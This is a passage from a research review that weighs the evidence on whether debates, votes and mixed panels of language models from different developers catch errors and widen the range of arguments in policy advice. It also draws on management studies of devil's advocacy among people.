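| Mixed models debate selectively | 65.5% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 81.5% |

The last column roughly breaks down the gain. Repeating one model added 4.5 points, mixing models added another 5.5, and selective debate added 10 more. But Niu and Zhang do not report how DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-Plus scored alone, so the gain from mixing may just mean that one of them is better than GPT-4o mini. Mixture-of-agents also came within 2.5 points of selective debate, a difference of five questions out of 200.

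The fall from 92 to 64.5 percent when copies of one model debated school maths problems is also suspicious, because Du and colleagues found in 2023 that debate improved results on the same kind of problem. The fall may have been caused by something about this version of debate, such as the way it recorded answers.

The selective method seems to have skipped debate only when all three models agreed. Niu and Zhang set the threshold for skipping debate at 0.67 and describe this as two of the three agreeing, but two-thirds is 0.667, just below the threshold. The models debated 59.5 percent of the harder knowledge questions, which fits this reading. When they skipped debate on those questions, their shared answer was right 96.3 percent of the time.

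Debate may have helped considerably on the contested questions. Selective debate was right on 71 percent of them, and the mixed vote was right on about 55 percent if it started from the same answers. Some of the difference may come from extra computation, because selective debate used about 16,500 tokens per question and a three-model vote needs only three calls. Nobody tested the vote with as much computation, for example by asking each model five times.

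Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, also found that selective debate can be worthwhile. Their system asks one model to criticise its own answer and starts a debate only if the wording suggests hesitation. It cut token use by up to 92 percent and raised accuracy by up to 13.5 percent.

The best-supported part of the gain from debate comes from collecting independent answers. Choi and colleagues, as cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, found that voting on the models' first answers explains most of the improvement usually credited to debate. Mixing different models probably helps too, but researchers often add stronger models at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Argument seems most likely to help on questions where good models disagree, but what it adds at equal cost is still unclear.

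All of these results come from maths, puzzles, quizzes and fact-checking, where agreement between models is often a good sign that they are right, but it may not be for the class-size memo. If three models all approve the memo without noticing that experienced teachers will leave poor schools, a selective system will skip the debate and the legislator will never hear the objection. Selective debate is therefore a safe way to save money only if the models don't all miss the same problems.

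## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

A legislator who wants three opinions on the class-size memo might ask one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, expecting them to make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, all three may accept the same false claim, and she will take their agreement as confirmation.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated, because they are usually right. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will, on average, both be right on 81 percent of questions and both be wrong on 1 percent. Agreement on 82 percent of questions is therefore not evidence that they share a weakness.

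Error consistency is a measure that allows for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *O* is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *E* is the share that their accuracies alone would produce. If κ is 0, the errors coincide as often as chance predicts. If it is 1, they fall on exactly the same questions.

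Suppose two models each check 100 claims from policy memos and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 claims and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement, *E*, is 0.68. Suppose they are actually both right on 74 and both wrong on 14. The observed agreement, *O*, is 0.88, and κ is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63. The legislator is left with 14 claims on which neither model corrects the other, rather than the 4 she might have expected.

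If a question has several wrong answers, researchers can also count how often two models that both get it wrong choose the same answer. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

### Rival companies, similar errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected by chance.

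The chance figures are a little too low, because they treat all wrong options as equally tempting. Exam writers usually include a wrong option that appeals to people who half know the subject, and unrelated models would choose it too. Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing them with chance. In the 71-model dataset, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if the models shared a developer, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of the 13-point difference may be because strong models fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Even so, two strong models from rival companies may share more mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company.

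Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

More recent models show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation between their errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

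independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *k* = 9 judges and *r* = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest pair. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people gave, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80 people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

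Forecasts are closer to what a policy memo contains. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

None of this means that mixing families is useless. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it does make errors less correlated, though with little practical benefit. They show why with a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

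*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *r* is again the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. If *r* is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within families, both models accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. If *r* is 0.26, their average across families, the overlap is 8.2 percent. If *r* stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15 percent of false claims, the overlap is 6.8 percent.

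Tests of 15 models left the benefit of pairing models from different families uncertain. The tests used simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another type, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for same-family pairs.

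Shared mistakes can also bias the judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version. The effect also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from a different family than the debaters, as Mazur does, doesn't fully prevent it. If the judge and the defender of smaller classes both overestimate the supply of teachers, the judge may find the defender's mistake convincing.

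### When one model is right and the vote is wrong

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* combined 15 models' answers to 305 multiple-choice questions by vote. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The strongest models, from four different companies, tended to give the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

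The Colombian study concludes that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised method of combining their answers recovers that knowledge. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but this is weaker evidence of collective knowledge than it looks. Fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7 percent, of questions. Even the worst model was right 58 percent of the time, so the models weren't guessing at random, but when only one or two of them chose the right option, they may have been lucky.

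Removing the answer options makes luck less likely. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), every model in the pool failed on the same 12.7 percent of a set of graduate science questions asked without options. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, cannot get those questions right. A debate sometimes can. Du and colleagues saw groups reach a right answer that no copy had started with. Chen also found that all 67 models in a larger pool missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. An organiser who tests critics only in pairs may therefore underestimate how many flaws the whole group will miss.

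On about 43 of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right but the vote was wrong. Debate might recover these answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. A central condition is that at least one model starts with an answer that points clearly to the truth. A lucky guess wouldn't meet this condition, because the model would have no good argument for it. On 22 of the Colombian questions, only one to three of the 15 models were right.

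Experiments in which models revise their answers are discouraging. In the maths debates run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, at least one copy of Ministral solved 53 percent of the problems, but the group's final answer was right on only 21 percent. For Llama on knowledge questions, the figures were 69 and 45 percent.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, ran a similar test with models from three developers. The models used the same search results to decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out, about a quarter of which concerned politics. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. Debate was right about 76 percent of the time, worse than any of the three models alone. Kota attributes this to confident models with wrong answers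 persuading models that had been right.

Still, when all three models independently gave the same answer with high confidence, as they did on 47 percent of the questions, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. A legislature could use such agreement to decide which factual claims staff should check first. Relying on it would be less safe for forecasts, because these questions were about past events, which the search results often reported.

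A debate with assigned sides might recover more, because the attacker has to argue against the popular answer. Nobody has tried this on the Colombian questions, and it would succeed only if the judge recognised the better argument. Models debating from memory could not settle some of the hardest questions, which referred to a document they hadn't been given or to a court ruling from after their training. Letting the debaters search would help more with those questions than adding debaters.

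### Forty policies with known effects

Little evidence exists on whether models make the same errors on policy questions. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four models on 40 real policies whose effects researchers had estimated in peer-reviewed studies. The models answered some questions with yes or no and others by choosing whether something had increased, decreased or not changed significantly. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for 8,000 answers in all.

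Some of the findings are surprising. For example, when daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, lateness increased, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. The last column below covers the eight surprising cases that required a direction as the answer.

| Model | All answers correct | Surprising cases, direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.5% |
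| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 43.2% |

Taking the most common of a model's ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent, because the models mostly repeated the same mistakes. Just 39 percent of all answers were correct on the daycare question, and 38 percent on a question about whether laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns affect violent crime.

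GPT-5.2 can't have failed on the hardest cases in the same way as the other three models, although the results look like a shared blind spot and the study describes these cases as failures across all models. GPT-5.2 got only 22 of its 400 answers on the eight surprising cases wrong, so even if all 22 were about daycare fines, it was right on that question more than half the time. The other three models must then have been right at most a third of the time, no better than guessing among three options. If each of the four models had one vote, the majority would probably have been wrong about daycare fines while GPT-5.2 was right.

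Using the best model alone, without a panel, would have worked well here, but only because somebody already knew the answers and could tell which model was best. On a new policy, a legislator would see only that three models disagreed with one. She would need the reasons for the minority answer, and a debate could provide them, whereas a vote would discard them.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy from 80.8 to 95.5 percent, far more than voting did. On the surprising cases that asked for a direction, it rose from 70 to 84 percent. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer every time and still correct it when prompted to examine the mechanism. A debate opponent might prompt this too, although the study did not test debate. An opponent could also make answers worse, since accuracy fell to 57.1 percent when the instructions mentioned an invented consensus among analysts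 that the policy had no effect.

The sample has only forty cases, all from a single author, and the last column of the table is based on just eight of them. The author also decided which findings counted as surprising, and three other people who classified them agreed only moderately with one another. The studies are well known, so GPT-5.2 may have remembered more of them. Researchers still dispute some of the findings, including the one about handgun laws. The results are good evidence that repeating a model's answer does little to correct policy errors, but they can't show how often models from different developers share those errors.

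### Choosing models that err differently

Pavlíček and colleagues directly tested whether an auditor from a different model family would be more independent. In the fact-checking Tribunal described earlier, they replaced the 27B Qwen auditor with a Gemma model of similar size from Google. Among the claims that the 27B Qwen judge had got wrong and on which the Tribunal reached a verdict, the Tribunal was also wrong on 32 of 59 (54%) with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 (46%) with the Qwen auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the Gemma auditor was more independent.

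When judging alone, the 27B Qwen and Gemma models had an error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the 27B and 9B Qwen models. Both 27B models often declined to decide, unlike the 9B model. The Tribunal improved the 27B judge most when the 9B model was its auditor. A cautious model and a bolder one may therefore complement each other better than two cautious models from different companies, but this evidence comes from only a few combinations on one set of claims.

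Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses have similar patterns, they compress better together than apart. For responses *x* and *y*, the distance is

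(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*),

where *C* is the compressed length and *xy* is the two responses joined together. If the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is 300 / 500 = 0.6. If they had more in common and compressed to 550 together, it would be 0.3.

Responses can also seem close just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the scrambled ones could predict. The remaining distance depends on how each model orders and structures its text.

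Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Tieman and Markou then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and took the top 200. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by equally capable groups. Right answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and the rest of the drop in wrong answers came from questions on which no answer had a majority. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer errors.

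That is a small but useful gain for a method that needs only ordinary responses. But all ten benchmarks had fixed answers, and nobody has shown that models chosen this way notice different omissions in a policy memo. An organiser can test this by giving the candidate models the same memos with planted flaws. She should drop the models that find few flaws, then look for a group in which the fewest flaws are missed by every member, even if that means including a weaker critic, as in the five-critic calculation.

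For claims without a known answer, she can use a check from Gorbett and colleagues. She asks each model, in separate conversations, whether it is true that the colleges can train enough teachers in six years, and whether it is true that they cannot. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both must share an error. Depending on the dataset, this check caught 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't catch the error if both models consistently answer that the colleges can train enough teachers when they can't.

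## Whether several models raise a wider range of policy arguments

Three models could each write the legislator an accurate memo about smaller classes, and all three could fail to mention that experienced teachers will move from poor schools to rich ones. Tests with answer keys count the wrong answers that models share, but not the arguments they all omit. To measure those omissions, researchers need a list of arguments the models could have made, which they could compile, for example, from what people wrote about the same question.

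### Essays by people and by models

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses human essays from two publications. (A different team, whose first author is also called Kim, studied correlated wrong answers.) The first source is Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that invited several writers to answer the same question and ended in 2018. The paper uses 195 of these debates, with 1,039 essays of about 350 words each. It also uses 61 forums from the magazine Boston Review, with 448 replies of about 1,150 words each. It leaves out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models wrote years after most of the people did.

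GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 answered the same questions without searching the web. A sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked out each essay's main argument and compared it with the others from the same debate. It labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and the top two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs. They agreed with each other about what was a match 90 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each of them 93 percent of the time.

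An argument is unique if no other argument in its group matches it. Matches are more likely in bigger groups, so Kim and colleagues calculated how often an argument would be unique in samples of the same size, usually five. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument. If a sample of five includes one of them, there is a 50% chance that it also includes the other, so each writer's argument counts as half unique.

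| | Unique, people | Unique, models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting reasons, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

The rows on supporting reasons compare only essays that make the same main argument, from 16 debates and 16 forums.

The gap in the top row is very large, but the comparison is a little unfair to the models. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a question several times and then reduced its answers to one representative argument, which removed anything it raised only occasionally. They did nothing similar to the human essays. Debate editors also presumably look for writers who disagree, so the arguments of five staff members in one legislator's office might overlap more than these writers' did. The 3.4 percent is still a good guide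 to what she would get if she asked five companies' models for their usual view, which is nearly the same argument five times.

The models' arguments were mostly sensible. In the New York Times debates, 77 percent of their main arguments matched something at least one person had written.

### Asking for variety and pooling the answers

A tournament organiser would normally want more than each model's usual view. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked each model to write as many essays as the debate had human writers, all at once, and to vary the claims and reasons as widely as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, higher than the share for the human writers.

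But a varied set of arguments can still omit many that people made. Gemini's essays covered only 55 percent of the distinct human arguments, and Claude's covered 50 percent, the lowest share. Pooling all five models raised coverage to 73.9 percent. The pool included 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that a single writer had made.

These figures imply that about 80 of every 100 distinct human arguments were each made by only one writer. The pool missed roughly 26 of those 80 and almost none of the other 20.

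Each model found about half of the human arguments, and 26 percent were missed by all five. That share is much closer to the 30 percent in the earlier example of five critics with a shared blind spot than to the 3 percent for independent critics. A legislator who pools the arguments of five models therefore gets a considerably longer list than any one model would give her, but a shorter one than if the models overlooked different things.

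The models recovered two-thirds of the arguments that only one human writer in a debate had made. That is rather impressive, although the models had about 27 essays per debate and the people had about five. Missing the rest doesn't mean that the models share a peculiar habit of thought, because some arguments are hard to think of, and every other human writer in the debate missed them too.

The pool found 79.0 percent of the human arguments on questions with two clear sides and 69.7 percent on open-ended ones. A tournament motion has two sides, which should help. But the models may cover a narrow question, such as whether to cut class sizes from 30 to 20, better than a more useful one, such as "How should the state spend $1 billion on young pupils?"

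Depending on the model, 40 to 52 percent of the models' varied arguments matched no human argument in the New York Times debates. Some may be filler, and others may be good points that five essayists didn't get to. Nobody assessed which were which, so these arguments aren't evidence for or against the models.

### Are Americans too obsessed with cleanliness?

The New York Times asked nine writers this question in one debate. The table lists some of the main arguments and how many writers and models made each.

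| Argument | Writers, of 9 | Models' usual view, of 5 | Models asked for variety, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene but stop chasing total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, which saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began in the 19th century and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rigid control is futile, so accept life's mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
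| Religious purification is a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fear of germs cuts people off from each other | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans aren't too clean, but careless in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models began with the same moderate position, which concedes something to each side. When asked for variety, four also raised hand washing and four raised advertising. Kim and colleagues write that the models missed the arguments about culture, control and religion, but their table shows that one model raised each. Using all five models would therefore have produced all three arguments, but dropping the wrong model to save money would have lost at least one.

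The last argument in the table, that people are clean in private and careless in public, rejects the premise of the question of whether people are too clean. No human writer made this argument. One example can't establish that models are good at challenging a question's framing, but the class-size motion needs this kind of challenge.

A rare argument isn't always a useful one. For example, a health official deciding whether to pay for hand-washing lessons could safely ignore the argument about religion. Kim and colleagues measured how distinctive arguments were, but did not judge whether they were true or important.

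### Supporting reasons when the side is fixed

In a tournament, the organiser decides which side each model argues, so variety has to come mostly from the supporting reasons. The lower rows of the first table are therefore at least as relevant as the upper ones. Among essays that defended the same main argument, people's reasons were unique 41.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent for models' reasons. Asking the models for variety raised their figure to 22.9 percent.

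Giving the model a character to play helped less. Kim and colleagues gave each model one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. When the same model imitated different writers, an average of 18.4 percent of its reasons were unique, compared with 6.8 percent when five models imitated the same writer. An organiser who asks one model to speak as a teacher and another as a taxpayer may therefore get less varied reasons than the roles suggest.

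The models' reasons were also more general than the human writers'. On cybersecurity, one human writer argued that companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software updates, whereas a model wrote that cybersecurity failures "create significant externalities". In the class-size debate, a similarly general objection would warn of "implementation challenges", while a specific one would give the legislator something to investigate, such as a warning that experienced teachers in South Central Los Angeles will take new jobs in richer areas. An organiser could ask attackers to name a place, a group or a number in every objection, though nobody has tested whether this would produce rarer arguments or only invented details.

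The scoring can discourage rare arguments too. Kim and colleagues gave essays to six automatic evaluators, including two reward models, which are programs trained to predict what people prefer. All six tended to favour essays with common main arguments over essays with unique ones. Among human essays, they did so in 59 to 75 percent of debates, although the lowest figure could be due to chance. Common arguments may often be common because they are good. But if a tournament's judge has the same preference, an attacker will win more often with the familiar objection about cost than with one no other model has raised.

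Two other doubts about the study seem less serious. First, the models could have read the older debates during training, which should have helped them recover the human arguments. In six recent Boston Review forums, most of them too new for at least some of the models to have seen, 84.0 percent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models'. Second, a Gemini model did the labelling, and another Gemini model wrote some of the essays. The human checks make a large matching error unlikely, but they covered only 100 pairs.

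A more important limitation for a tournament is that no opponent replied to the models' essays, so the study couldn't measure how many of the missing arguments a reply would have prompted.

### Whether debating adds new arguments

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) examined how debates between models develop. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral debated 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship. Each debate had eight turns of four or five sentences, and Lai ran every motion in the six official languages of the United Nations.

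Another model split each speech into separate claims. Lai then used a program that turns each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each claim's score is its similarity to the closest claim from any earlier turn, and a speech's score is the average of its claims' scores.

Similarity scores rose as the debates went on. Some of this rise was unavoidable, because a closing speech has many more earlier claims to resemble than a second speech does. A good rebuttal also scores high, because "the colleges cannot train enough teachers" is close in meaning to the claim it denies. When people checked individual pairs of claims, the scores poorly predicted which pairs were actually repetitive, although repetition was more common among the highest scores. The measure is therefore better for comparing large sets of debates than for marking one speech.

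In a second set of debates, Lai told the models to add at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, affected group or trade-off in every speech, and to extend earlier points instead of restating them. This reduced similarity across the languages. The instruction is easy to add, so a policy tournament might as well include it. But a debater can satisfy it with a new example of an old objection, so a lower similarity score doesn't show that anyone raised a consideration the legislator didn't already have. In *Argument Collapse*, asking for variety also made the essays differ more from one another, but they still didn't cover all the human arguments.

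Debates in Chinese repeated themselves more than debates in English, by about 0.05 on a scale where 1 is identical meaning. The gap appeared with all four debaters and all three of the programs Lai used to measure meaning, and the novelty instruction did not significantly narrow it. But after an adjustment for how similar unrelated claims look in each language, the gap reversed with one of the three programs, so part of it may come from the measurement. Lai compared claims only within each debate, so the results don't show whether a Chinese debate on class sizes would raise points that an English one misses, which may be more useful for an organiser looking for variety to know.

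Debate can also narrow the range of views if the debaters' positions converge, as when models revise their answers to match the majority. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues had models play partisans discussing political issues, and the partisans tended to move towards the model's own leaning. When the researchers retrained the model to change its leaning, the partisans moved towards the new one. Those models are old, and a tournament debater has to keep defending its side whatever the model's leaning. Still, if one model plays both the teachers' union and the taxpayers' association, the two may end up taking similar moderate positions.

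Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found a shift in the other direction, from balance to taking sides. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas and political controversies, and gave five models the option of a neutral answer. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to pick a side when they judged two opposing answers, or when two copies debated and a third gave the verdict.

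This is a reason to be careful with verdicts on contested policies, but a debate that ends in a one-sided verdict can still raise more considerations than the neutral answer did. For example, "Small classes have benefits and costs" is neutral but tells the legislator almost nothing. Radharapu and colleagues counted neutral outcomes, not arguments, so their result doesn't show whether the debates widened or narrowed the range of considerations.

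### Monolith's decision rounds

Public records from Monolith (2026), a project at the MIT Media Lab, show how often models from different companies choose the same policy. One of three models writes a question with five or six options. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT 5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash then each answer it eight times, with a short explanation. They vote without debating or reading each other's answers.

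A stored set of results from July 2026 includes 38 decided rounds.

| Result | Rounds |
|---|---|
| All 24 answers the same | 12 |
| All three models usually chose the same option, with some stray answers | 9 |
| The models' usual choices differed | 17 |

The three models agreed on a favourite in 21 of 38 rounds, or 55 percent. Two of the unanimous rounds were about how a city should make housing affordable, and all 48 answers favoured allowing denser building. In another unanimous round, all 24 answers favoured paying for a city's water pipes with long-term bonds.

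Unanimity on these questions is hard to interpret because none of them has a known right answer. One of the voters also wrote the options, and may have made one look better than the rest. Two rounds on carbon taxes show how much the choice of options matters. The models always chose equal rebates for all residents over help targeted at poor communities when asked how a state should spend the revenue, but always chose targeted rebates when asked how to design a national tax. In the second case, equal payments came only with a high tax that took effect immediately, so the models may have been rejecting the high tax and not the equal payments.

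An option called a "hybrid" appeared in seven of the 38 rounds and won three. Choosing at random would have produced 1.3 wins on average, and three or more about 13 percent of the time, so the count is too small to show a preference for compromise. The count also depends on wording. In one housing round, the hybrid option was described in its own text as spreading the money "thinly", and it got no votes. In another round, a plan to review risky suppliers closely and others lightly was surely a compromise and won all 24 votes, but nobody called it a hybrid. Hybrids also won later rounds on school testing and grading, but adding those rounds because a hybrid won them would bias the count.

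By September 2026, Monolith had restarted with a different panel, and its *Decision Round Dashboard* listed 11 decided rounds, six of them marked unanimous. That label can overstate agreement. In one round, Grok 4.5 ran out of time, so the "unanimous" result came from 16 answers by the other two models. A round on factory maintenance, won by a hybrid, also rested on 16 answers from two models.

Monolith combines the answers using the method from *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026). A model that always gives the same answer keeps its whole vote, while one whose answers vary passes part of its vote to models with similar reasoning. On 12,032 exam questions, this method raised the accuracy of one small model's repeated answers to 42.2 percent, from 40.7 percent with a majority vote. In the July rounds, two of the three models had the same favourite 36 times,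 and the method made no difference in those cases because the majority's option always won.

The losing answers may be more useful to a legislator. In Monolith's *District AI Tutoring Rollout Strategy*, the winning option was a hybrid that capped pupils' hours with an AI tutor. Claude chose a one-year pause for a randomised trial in seven of its eight answers. It also preferred a trial in an earlier round on AI tutoring and in the round on grading, and the other two models outvoted it each time. These three rounds can't show how often Claude takes this position, but a school board would want to hear the case for a trial before spending money.

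The explanations add little to the range of arguments. In the tutoring round, all 24 explanations began with considerations that the question had already listed, such as teachers' objections, screen time and uneven results. The models had to choose from a list and justify the choice briefly, which did little to prompt other considerations. An organiser who wanted to use such a panel to find omissions would have to ask each model what the question and its options leave out before asking it to choose.

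## Whether an assigned opponent argues its side in earnest

A tournament assigns the sides, so the model attacking the class-size memo might recommend smaller classes if the legislator asked it directly. Some of the intelligence managers interviewed after the 1973 war distrusted opponents who were only playing a role. Researchers have tested for decades whether this worry is justified with people, but have only recently begun to test it with models.

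### Devil's advocates in management experiments

In 1986, the management researchers Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to reach a decision. In devil's advocacy, some members attack a plan. In dialectical inquiry, they also propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In the consensus method, members discuss the problem until they agree. The researchers gave groups a business case and had judges rate their plans and assumptions. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better decisions than consensus, but members liked them less.

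In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) also found that groups of middle managers made better decisions using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy than using consensus. Members re-examined their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept their group's decision. The two conflict methods did equally well. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either conflict method did better than their average member working alone, while consensus groups did not.

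Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which statistically combined separate studies, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*. Experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies of working managers favoured dialectical inquiry. Case studies can't show what the same managers would have decided without the method, so the experiments are better evidence that an opponent helps, but they don't show that it helps legislators.

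The measures of a good decision are also debatable. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a business game instead of a written case. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research, which they counted as better long-term planning. But spending more isn't always wise, and the study tested each method on only four groups of students and two of managers. This time, people were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus.

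### The same words from a sincere dissenter

These experiments compared an assigned opponent with no opponent, whereas the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared an assigned opponent with a sincere one in two experiments. She describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The messages they read came from a script. All the participants favoured a low sum. In some groups, one scripted member argued for a high sum, and the others believed either that she meant it or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, people who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate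 listed more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published the second experiment in 2001. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion the group didn't know, one who disagreed with what she was arguing, or one who agreed with it. Sincere dissent led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones, than devil's advocacy did. It made no difference which kind of devil's advocate they heard. Even when the group knew she believed her own argument, she was less effective than a sincere dissenter if the experimenter had assigned her the role.

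Because the arguments were scripted, the experiments can't show whether assigned advocates argue worse. They show that listeners respond differently to someone playing a role. A legislator who knows that the organiser assigned the sides could respond differently too. But Nemeth measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether they reached a correct decision. If an attacker points out that the colleges can't train enough teachers, the legislator can check this whether or not the attacker was sincere.

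Assigned advocates might also argue worse because, according to Business Standard's *Book Extract*, they gain little by challenging the consensus vigorously. A model trained to win debates has more incentive to do so, but tournaments normally use models trained for other purposes.

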